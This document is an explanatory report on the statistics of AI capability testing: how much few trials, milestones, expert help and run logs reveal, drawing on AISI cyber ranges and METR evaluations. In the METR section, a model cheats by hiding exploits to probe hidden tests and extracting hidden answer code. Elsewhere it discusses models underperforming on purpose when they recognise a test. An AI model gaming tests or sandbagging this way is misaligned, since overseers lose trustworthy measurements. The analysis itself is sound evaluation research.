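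These ranges are wide. The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same p, and nine successes between them, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 18 percent of the time. Even the gap between Opus 4.6, which never finished, and the first Mythos Preview could be luck, since a similar calculation gives about 10 percent. AISI's average step counts, 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, separate the models better than the yes/no results do, because they include partial progress in failed attempts. One success more or less also matters little at this sample size. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the result of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, whereas AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. The first count puts p between 3 and 56 percent, and the second between 7 and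 65 percent.

Cooling Tower is AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete it, but AISI warned at the time against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. By May the newer version had completed the range three times. This doesn't show that the first version could have done it, because a new checkpoint is a different model with its own p. But anyone reassured about "Mythos Preview" by the April failure would have been out of date within weeks, and they could not have predicted this from any interval computed from the April runs.

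These intervals also apply only to a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI found that the models' progress was still increasing at that limit, so p would probably be higher for an attacker with a larger budget.

The counts are more decisive when a model succeeds every time. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The exact intervals are 74–100 percent and 72–100 percent. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval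 from 72 to 62 percent, so the decision rule still matters. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. How much that shows depends on how many times it tried, since three failures would allow a p of up to 0.63 and twelve a p of up to 0.22.

At least on simulated networks, tests like this one are fairly easy to repeat, so running only ten trials is more a choice than a necessity. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If no run succeeds, it takes 59 runs to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 0.05. Those runs would cost about $10,000 at that price, and testers could do many of them at once.

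### How a prior changes the answer

A confidence bound does not include what people knew before the test. Bayes' theorem combines that knowledge, expressed as a prior belief, with the test result to give a credible interval, which is a range that contains p with a stated probability. With only one trial, the interval depends mostly on the prior.

Two testers, one open-minded and one sceptical, watch the same model fail once. Before the trial, the open-minded tester treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while the sceptic thought p was probably small, with an average of 0.05. The sceptic's prior has the density 19(1 − p)^18, which is what the open-minded tester would believe after 18 failures. To update, each multiplies their prior by 1 − p, the chance of a failure, and rescales it so that the total probability is 1.

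The open-minded tester's average for p falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the sceptic's from 0.050 to 0.048. The first is now 95 percent sure that p is below 0.78, and the sceptic is 95 percent sure that it is below 0.14. Suppose the threshold is a p of 0.1. These are the probabilities that each would give to the model being above it:

| | Open-minded tester | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 90% | 14% |
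| After one failure | 81% | 12% |
| After one success instead | 99% | 39% |
| After ten failures | 31% | 5% |

The single failure hardly changes either tester's view, so they still disagree about as much as before. A success changes the sceptic's view a lot because the sceptic did not expect it. Even after ten failures, the two testers disagree widely.

Several priors are meant to assume nothing about p, and they give different results. After ten failures, the open-minded tester's flat prior gives an average for p of 0.083. The Jeffreys prior, which is also standard and puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 0.045. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises this objection and argues that people should put what they actually know into the prior. It recommends candid figures over deliberately cautious ones, because cautious figures can backfire when someone uses them in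 a later decision.

Upper limits show what a test has failed to exclude, but they make poor estimates and can mislead a developer who uses them to rank models. Suppose model A has failed in 3 of 3 trials and model B has succeeded in 3 of 10. The one-sided 95 percent upper limits are 0.63 for A and 0.61 for B, so a developer who ranks the models by these limits would put stronger safeguards on the one that has never succeeded. A's limit is higher only because A has had so few trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related criticism of the rule of three, that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. The product of the upper limits for three separate events is much more pessimistic than "95 percent" suggests, since all three probabilities would have to be at their limits at once.

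### Stopping a series early

Testers do not have to fix the number of trials in advance. In a sequential test, they update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop once it is decisive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, to the claim that p is below a threshold p₀. They report that when the capability is absent, it gives the same guarantees as a test with a fixed number of trials, with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average.

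Suppose the testers want to tell a model with p = 0.05 from one with p = 0.01, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05 by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each success multiplies them by 5. The testers stop when the product reaches 19 or 1/19. If the model never succeeds, they stop after 72 failures, and each success adds 39 to the number of failures needed to reach 1/19. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs 181 trials, and the testers conclude that p = 0.01 if they see four or fewer successes. The first method usually needs fewer trials when the early results strongly favour one value.

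However, a sequential test cannot improve on the exact bound. Excluding a p of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 failures, whatever the stopping rule. Testers who can run only three trials therefore gain almost nothing from a sequential test, except that it accounts for how they decide when to stop. If they instead compute an ordinary confidence bound after each trial and stop when they like the result, the true error rate will be higher than the stated one.

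Testing for several capabilities at once also raises the overall error rate. With twenty separate tests, each with a 5 percent error rate, at least one false reassurance is quite likely. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use two standard corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides α by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, α falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the number of failures needed to show that the success rate p is below 0.05 rises from 59 to 104 for each capability. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

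### How far one result can move belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a test could show if it went as well as possible. This limit, which Kaur calls the evidential ceiling, is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes/no trial.

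Compare two hypotheses: that the success probability has a worrying value p_u, or that it has an acceptable value p_s. The likelihood ratio for n failures in a row is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

With a fixed set of prompts, zero successes is the strongest possible evidence for the acceptable value, p_s, over the worrying value, p_u. That result multiplies the odds of the worrying value by Λ₀, so no other result can lower them further. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, and sets p_s at half of p_u. If p_u is 0.1 percent, Λ₀ is 0.77, so zero successes lowers the odds of the worrying value by less than a quarter. If p_u is 1 percent, 138 prompts with no successes are enough to halve the odds, and 458 are enough to cut them to a tenth.

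The formula also gives a boundary for any budget. If N is the largest feasible number of trials, r is p_s divided by p_u, and τ is the likelihood ratio that the testers want to reach, then a zero-success result can be convincing enough only if the worrying rate exceeds roughly

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

For 100,000 trials, with r and τ both 0.5, Kaur's boundary, p_u, is about 1.4 in 100,000. The approximation fails for very small N, but the exact formula can still be solved. Even to halve the odds of p_u relative to half that rate, p_u must be at least 0.13 for ten trials, 0.34 for three and 0.67 for one. A few trials can therefore be informative about capabilities that a model would show often, but not about rare ones.

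Failed trials are stronger evidence when capable and incapable models have very different success rates. If a capable model would succeed half the time and an incapable one 5 percent of the time, one failure roughly halves the odds that the model is capable, and ten failures cut them about 600-fold. Kaur makes the same point about skilled red-teamers who adapt their approach as they go. If a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If it would instead succeed against 85 percent of safe models, even five failed campaigns lower those odds less than eightfold. We therefore need to know the success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones to judge how much a failed campaign shows.

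One failure therefore multiplies the odds that a model is capable by, at best, the rate at which capable models fail the test. To get a tenfold reduction from one trial, the testers must be confident that a capable model would succeed at least 90 percent of the time. Kaur says that measuring this success rate requires a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability, and that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. The Last Ones now has something like a positive control, because the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. A model of the same ability would fail a single attempt about 40 percent of the time, so one failure by a new model would multiply the odds that it matches Mythos Preview, rather than being unable to do the task at all, by 0.4. Given the interval of 26–88 percent for the success rate, the true multiplier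 could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74.

Kaur concludes that when harm is fairly common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm. For 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1 percent, it is 1.4 times as strong, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is easy to misread, because both results are evidence against the worrying rate. At that rate, about five harmful outputs would be expected from the worrying model and about two or three from the acceptable one, and one harm is fewer than either. Zero harms lower the odds of the worrying rate about 14-fold, and one harm lowers them about 7-fold. The single harm still proves that the model can produce a harmful output.

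### When the scoring is wrong or the trials are not independent

Everything so far assumes that the scorer never makes a mistake. If a scorer wrongly records a success in 2 percent of trials, a model that cannot do the task at all has an 18 percent chance of at least one recorded success in ten. If the scorer instead overlooks 30 percent of successes, ten recorded failures allow a p of up to 0.37 rather than 0.26.

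Independence is harder to achieve, and it depends first on what counts as one trial. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the results of the last, has run one campaign and therefore one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 illustrates the confusion over what counts as a trial. The company tested 328 prompts and found four for which the model gave a response worse than a reference refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report in the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

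Trials that share a prompt template or a scaffold tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. Ten trials in one group with a correlation of 0.1 give about as much information as five independent trials. If the average probability of success, p, is 0.26, the chance that all ten trials fail is 5 percent when they are independent and about 13 percent with this correlation. Using different tasks does not automatically solve the problem. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. They find that the number of samples needed depends on a measure of how much the test environments differ.

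The worst case is a fault that affects every trial. In AISI's Zero Energy range, a wrongly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. All 23 completed runs of the two Astra models took place on that network. These runs are strong evidence about p with the fault, but more runs on the same network could not have shown what p is without it. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

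A shared fault can also make every trial fail. Let w be the probability that the set-up is broken in a way that would stop even a capable model, perhaps because a tool doesn't work. The chance of n failures is then

w + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n

which never falls below w, however large n is. If w is 4 percent, the upper limit for p after ten failures rises from 0.26 to 0.37. If w is 5 percent or more, there is no 95 percent limit at all, even after a million failures. Testers have to estimate w separately, for instance by checking that a person or another model can complete the task with the same tools.

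## Can one long run be split into parts that yield more evidence?

The pass/fail result of a long trial leaves out much of what the agent did. On AISI's cyber range, the number of steps completed separated two models better than the number of successes did, so partial progress contains information. Testers can try to use it by testing each step on its own, helping the agent past the points where it gets stuck, or reading the log of the run. They can also replace the long test with many short ones. All of these methods require fewer full trials, but each assumes something that full trials would have shown directly.

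### Multiplying the steps

If an agent completes each of a task's two steps with probability 0.1, it completes the whole task with probability 0.01. A hundred full trials would then produce one success on average, with more than a one-in-three chance of producing none. About ninety of the trials would end at the first step and provide no evidence about the second. Testers can instead run the agent a hundred times on each step, with the first step already done for it when they test the second, and multiply the two success rates. This reduces the standard deviation of their estimate from about 0.010 to about 0.004.

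Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this as the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). A milestone is an intermediate step of a long task that testers can score separately. If the agent has to pass k milestones in order, then

p = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_k | M_{k−1})

where each factor is the chance of passing a milestone once the agent has passed the one before. To estimate the later factors, Phuong and colleagues started the agent from a prepared state, in which a person's solution had already taken care of the earlier steps.

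They applied the method to self-proliferation, meaning tasks such as setting up an agent's own infrastructure or acquiring resources. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) says that the 2024 paper gave each milestone a flat prior and reported a 97.5 percent credible bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a full trial would succeed. With full trials alone, testers would need almost 10,000 failures in a row to reach the same bound.

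Forty short runs cannot contain as much information as 10,000 long ones, so most of the gain must come from assumptions. These are four upper limits for p from the same forty failures, all at 97.5 percent:

| How the testers combine the failures | Upper limit for p |
|---|---|
| Multiply a separate limit of 0.31 for each step | 1 in 110 |
| Flat prior for each step, credible bound | under 1 in 2,700 |
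| One joint confidence bound, steps independent | 1 in 16,600 |
| One joint confidence bound, steps possibly dependent | 1 in 11 |

The last two rows differ only in whether passing one step makes passing the next more likely. An agent must pass every step to finish, so the success probability of a step, p, cannot be lower than that of the whole task, q. The chance of forty failures is therefore at most (1 − q)^40, which is 2.5 percent at q = 0.088. Forty failed trials of the full task would give the same upper limit on q. If the steps are independent, the agent must pass four of them, each with a probability of at most 0.088, so the limit falls to 0.088⁴. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point to a similar result in software testing, that if a system fails only when all its parts fail, and those failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts separately gains nothing over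 testing the whole.

### Agents that take another route

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) compared milestone estimates with the success rates of full trials. It used ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each task got 100 full trials and 100 runs per milestone. Runs on later milestones started from one of the agent's own successful runs on the previous milestone, not from a person's solution.

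They scored the full trials in two ways. Under the strict rule, the agent had to submit the right value at every milestone, in order. Under the outcome rule, only the final answer counted, which is also what would matter to a victim. The milestone estimates agreed well with the strict scores, apart from one task. But they were lower than the outcome scores for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the outcome score was above the estimate's 97.5 percent limit. Here are five of the ten:

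| Task (milestones) | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Full trials, strict rule | Full trials, outcome rule | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (2) | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume (2) | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 67% (75%) | 72% | 76% | 14% |
| Double then double (8) | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

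(The last column belongs to a different method, described below.)

A list of milestones describes one way to do a task, but the agent may find another way or do the same steps in a different order. In a third of all trials of the scavenger hunt, which leads through a series of folders with a puzzle in each, the agent reached the right answer without getting every step right.

Some of the seven misses could be luck, because a rate from 100 trials has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The Collatz result, 76 percent against a limit of 75, is very weak evidence. The scavenger hunt and freon misses are far too large to be luck. The agent script is the most worrying case for dangerous capabilities, because it is the only one of the ten tasks where success was rare. The milestone estimate was 1 in 1,000, and the agent succeeded in 3 trials out of 100. Højmark and colleagues had also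 chosen tasks whose steps depend heavily on each other, which should favour the method. They expect the bias to be larger for tasks like debugging a big program, where there are several sensible places to begin.

### What a failure costs the attacker

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one full trial, but an attacker may try hundreds of times. How fast the risk grows depends on how much progress each failure destroys. To account for this, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the "Implement paper" failures in terms of step attempts, each a single try at one milestone. They asked how many step attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

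Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start, so that it needs four successes in a row. In B step attempts, such a streak can end at the fourth attempt, the fifth, and so on up to the last, which makes B − 3 possible positions. The forty failures limit the chance of a streak at any one position to 0.088⁴, so the risk is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1 percent up to B = 169. The formula overstates the risk a little, because a streak can begin only when the agent is back at the start, and failures at later steps use up attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore used a computer to bound the risk for every combination of step probabilities that the forty failures do not rule out, which raised the limit on B to 185. At B = 186, the risk exceeds 1 percent if all four step probabilities are 0.088.

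If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it still needs four successes, but they no longer have to be consecutive. If each step attempt has a 0.088 chance of success, the chance of four successes is 0.8 percent in ten attempts and 1.2 percent in eleven, so the risk stays below 1 percent only up to ten attempts. In 169 attempts, it would be above 99.9 percent. The same forty failures are thus compatible with a risk below 1 percent or with near certainty, depending on whether the attack lets the agent keep its progress, which the runs did not measure.

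The number of failures and the number of milestones affect the two cases very differently. These are the largest numbers of step attempts that keep the risk within 1 percent:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Failure sends the agent back to the start | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

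Going from four milestones to six takes twenty more runs and, when a failure sends the agent back to the start, multiplies the permitted attempts by about 1,300. This gain is suspect because the testers decide how finely to divide the task. It is real if the six steps are hard for unrelated reasons, but the two extra milestones add little evidence if the agent fails at all six because it lacks one ability, such as recovering from an error message.

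Many attacks fall between the two cases. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, but may lose everything if the defenders notice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones and so divide the task into stretches. If each step succeeds 1 time in 100, a stretch of one step takes about a hundred attempts and a stretch of three takes about a million. An attacker with ten thousand attempts will almost certainly get through the short stretch, so failed test runs there are only weak evidence of safety. For small risks, the most efficient plan spreads the runs evenly over the steps in stretches that the attacker would rarely complete even with all those attempts, and puts almost none on the other steps.

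The amount of testing needed also depends on how much progress the checkpoints let the attacker keep. For a four-step task and an attacker with a million step attempts, keeping the risk below 1 in 10,000 requires about 1,200 failures in testing if the attacker always has to start over, and about 16 million if the attacker keeps all progress.

### The assumption that the test cannot check

All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Under this assumption, whatever has happened earlier in the attack, the agent's chance of passing a step in real use is never higher than its chance when it starts from the state the testers prepared. The figures also assume that the agent cannot skip or bypass a milestone, but the outcome scores of Højmark and colleagues give some reason to doubt this.

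More runs from prepared states, however many, do not test this assumption. The assumption is about how those states compare with the states an agent reaches by its own work, and the testers observe only the prepared ones. When every run fails, as in "Implement paper", the agent never reaches a second milestone by itself, so the testers have nothing to compare the prepared states with.

The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. An agent that wrote its own code for the first step already knows where everything is, while an agent that starts from someone else's files has to find out. Starting from someone else's files can also make the next step easier, if they are cleaner than the agent's own would have been. The agent or its user may also learn from failures over a long campaign.

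A cause shared by several steps is harder to notice. Suppose 5 percent of users give the agent a tool that makes every step easy, and the agent never succeeds without it. Testers who draw a new user for each run will measure an average success rate of 5 percent at every step. These averages are correct, but multiplying them for a two-step task gives 0.25 percent. The true figure is 5 percent, because a user with the tool gets through both steps.

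If testers have some successes to work with, they can reduce the problem by starting later steps from the agent's own earlier work, as Højmark and colleagues did, or from the saved work of a stronger model. Otherwise they have to judge how different the prepared states are, which is a Type B evaluation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their numbers as a conditional calculation and warn against reading them as unconditional claims of safety.

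### Help from an expert

If an agent never passes a milestone, the milestone method gives a bound but no estimate. Phuong and colleagues had a second method for this case, expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent produces N possible continuations. The testers sort these from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th continuation, the method counts the help as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information and treats the step as having a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The estimate for the whole task is the product of the step probabilities. If the expert picks the first, first and third continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is ½ × ½ × 1/12, or 1 in 48.

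The factor is at most ½ even when every continuation on the list would have worked, so the estimate can be far too low. In "Double then double", the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on for eight milestones. It succeeds in 96 percent of full trials, but eight first choices give an estimate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4 percent, as shown in the table above. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the success rate for every task and that its estimates had little correlation with the true rates, so it could not rank the tasks by difficulty either.

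In theory, the correction for choosing a continuation should be the probability that the model produces it divided by the probability that the expert chooses it. For an easy step, that ratio is close to 1. Højmark and colleagues also argue that no later adjustment can fix the scores. An easy task can be padded with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", and each one adds at least another bit. Twenty of them lower the estimate by a factor of a million without making the task any harder, so an easy task and a hard one can have the same score.

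Expert help lets testers see what the agent does in parts of the task that it would hardly ever reach alone. A completed run shows that the model can produce every necessary action, at least as one option among N. This matters for the harm claim when the likely user is also an expert, who could choose among the model's suggestions in the same way.

### Reading the log of a failed run

A log can change what we can infer from a failure, although it does not add another trial. In the invented test from earlier, a capable model fails 40 percent of the time and an incapable one 98 percent. Suppose the logs show where each run stopped, and that a quarter of the capable model's failures come at the first step, compared with nine tenths of the incapable model's.

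| Result of one trial | Capable model | Incapable model | Likelihood ratio | Chance of capability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, log unread | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 9% |
| Failure at the first step | 10% | 88% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Failure later on | 30% | 10% | 3.1 | 43% |

A late failure is evidence that the model is capable, even though it is recorded as the same "no" as an early one. For a new model, the percentages for where runs stop will mostly come from judgement, perhaps supported by logs from older models.

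In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe software, developed mainly at AISI, for the big job of reading the logs. The program puts the recorded events on a timeline, has language models label what the agent was doing in each phase, and links each label to the relevant place in the log. They tried it on an agent working on the detector question from Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations. In that run, Claude Opus 4.7 produced about 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them through 79 sub-agents, which are further model copies that the main agent puts to work. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing, but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. This is a more specific reason to doubt the agent's research ability than a rejected paper, because it points to a missing activity.

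The labels are measurements and contain errors. Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts can reasonably choose among many judge models, scoring instructions and units of analysis, and that these choices can accumulate until nobody can reproduce the finding. Their program makes analysts define the categories beforehand and can have several models label the same log. Agreement among the models shows that the labels are consistent, but analysts still need to compare them with an expert's checked judgement to show that they are right. The program also labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may not match what they did.

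The steps in a log should not be counted as separate trials, because a good idea or a wrong turn early in a run affects everything after it. An agent that passes 22 of 32 steps has still followed only one path. Pilditch and colleagues say that their method does not make a small number of runs statistically sufficient.

### Why rerunning one task says little about others

Milestones, expert help and logs all provide evidence about one task, but a capability threshold usually covers a whole class of tasks, such as attacks on company networks. How much of the uncertainty about the class can rerunning one task remove?

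Suppose testers draw M tasks at random from the class and run each N times. Task i has its own success probability p_i. These probabilities have an average μ, which the testers want to know, and a variance τ², which describes how much the tasks differ. The success rate that the testers observe on one task can miss μ for two reasons:

1. The task may be easier or harder than average. This difference, p_i − μ, has variance τ².
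2. The N runs may be lucky or unlucky. This difference has variance σ_i² = p_i(1 − p_i)/N.

Luck averages out to zero whatever the task's difficulty, so the two differences are uncorrelated and their variances add. The observed rate for a randomly drawn task therefore has variance τ² + E[σ²], where E[σ²] is the average of σ_i² over the class. Averaging over M independent tasks divides this by M:

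Var = (τ² + E[σ²]) / M

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same formula from the law of total variance. The number of runs, N, appears only in σ², so increasing N shrinks σ² towards zero but leaves τ² unchanged.

For numbers, take an example from the same paper. An agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the remaining quarter. The average μ is 0.35, and

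τ² = 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.35)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.35)² = 0.0675

For both kinds of task p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.16, so E[σ²] is 0.16/N. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, then depends on how the testers divide their runs:

| Total runs | All on 1 task | Spread over 10 tasks | Spread over 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | – |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

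Ten runs on ten different tasks give more evidence about tasks in general than a thousand runs on one. The thousand runs show almost exactly what that task's probability is, whether 0.2 or 0.8, but not how common each kind of task is. If the testers care only about that one task, τ² does not apply and rerunning it is worthwhile.

With a single task, the testers cannot estimate τ² from their data because they have no other task to compare it with. They have to judge it from other evidence, such as how much older models' success rates varied from task to task. With many tasks and one run each, they can estimate the total variance, but they need repeated runs on at least some tasks to separate its two parts. Many published scores are reported without this separation. The UK AI Security Institute has complained that conventional analysis does not systematically quantify uncertainty across the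 levels of such data, which can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the class, but testers usually pick tasks they can build and score instead. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### From many cheap queries to a rare event

The average μ may not be the right target for a dangerous capability, because attackers can choose their tasks. In the example, an attacker who can recognise the easier kind of task succeeds 80 percent of the time, compared with an average of 35 percent. With millions of users, the relevant measure is how bad the worst of a very large number of requests will be, and no test can include them all.

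Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a small sample of short queries. For each query, they calculate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response shows the harmful behaviour. They often use the probability that the model gives to one specific harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. This can distinguish a query with a 1 in a million chance from one with a 1 in a thousand chance, when sampling a few responses to each would have shown only refusals.

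The next step is to extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the scores of the ten worst queries against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line, and they extend it to rarer queries. Suppose that the worst query in a hundred has p = 0.0001 and the worst in a thousand has p = 0.001. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. On a straight line it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of about 0.006, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.02.

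Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could compare the forecasts with the actual worst cases. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The share was 72 percent for forecasts of the single worst query over a range of sample sizes. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure for the single worst query, the other 28 percent were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

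The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they study attackers who do not adapt. A person who reads each refusal and rewrites the request draws from a different distribution, probably a worse one. The line also depends on only ten points, so another sample of queries can give quite a different forecast.

The method is also harder to apply to long tasks. Testers can calculate the probability that a model will write a particular short harmful answer, but an agent can take over a network in countless ways, and any one exact sequence of thousands of actions has a probability close to zero even for a very capable model. The method could help with single steps that a long attack depends on, such as whether the model will ever supply one missing fact. Testers would still have to combine the result for that step with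 results for the others, under the same assumptions as in the milestone method.

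## How is judgement turned into a stated confidence?

Some doubts about a capability test do not shrink with more trials, so someone has to judge how large they are. This is a Type B evaluation. The evaluator can leave the judgement unstated or express it as a figure that others can check and dispute.

### What more trials would not reveal

The most familiar of these doubts is about elicitation. A rerun with the same prompt and tools repeats whatever the testers got wrong. Scoring raises a similar doubt, because a strict judge who counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate of harm than a lenient one. According to Kaur, a stricter rule can even make a harm that was too rare for any feasible test common enough to measure. The scoring rule therefore affects both the number of trials needed and their results. A model may also reach the scored outcome by cheating.

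The task may also be unlike the real threat. If an agent takes over a simulated network that nobody is defending, further runs will not show how it would fare against staff who notice an intruder. Finally, a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose. Kaur argues that extra trials then cannot add more information than the policy of underperforming allows.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

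METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, gives models software tasks to estimate their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

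METR had to decide how to score those runs. It reported three estimates:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

Under the usual scoring rule, the 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of 8. Changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of at least 24, and both of the other estimates fall outside that interval. The interval describes only how much the result might vary under a fixed scoring rule, so it leaves out the largest uncertainty in the measurement. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5–40" would have been badly misled about how much METR knew.

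More runs would not show which rule is right. If a model copies the hidden answer, we learn very little about whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have, and counting it as a success overstates it if it couldn't. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. Few of METR's tasks are anywhere near 71 hours long, let alone 270, so the two higher estimates also rely on extrapolation. For a dangerous capability, it also matters whether the trick would work outside the test. A company's network has no equivalent of a bug in the scoring program, but it might have a badly protected password file.

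METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and so would not enable fully automated AI research. This approach seems sensible, but it is a Type B evaluation. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR gave no probability for its conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether it was 70 or 99 percent sure.

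### Putting a judged doubt into the arithmetic

Suppose that, before any trial, testers think there is a 0.4 chance that a model is capable of a task, meaning that it would succeed in half of its runs if they elicited it well. An incapable model never succeeds. The testers run three trials, and the model fails all three.

A capable model would fail three times in a row with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is capable is now

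0.4 × 0.125 / (0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6) = 0.08

This calculation assumes that the elicitation worked. Suppose the testers think there is a 0.3 chance that, if the model is capable, their elicitation missed the capability altogether, so that every trial would fail. A capable model then fails all three trials with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.39, and the result becomes

0.4 × 0.39 / (0.4 × 0.39 + 0.6) = 0.21

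One judged number has raised the answer from 8 to 21 percent. More failures cannot undo this:

| Failures in a row | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation certain to work | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0 |
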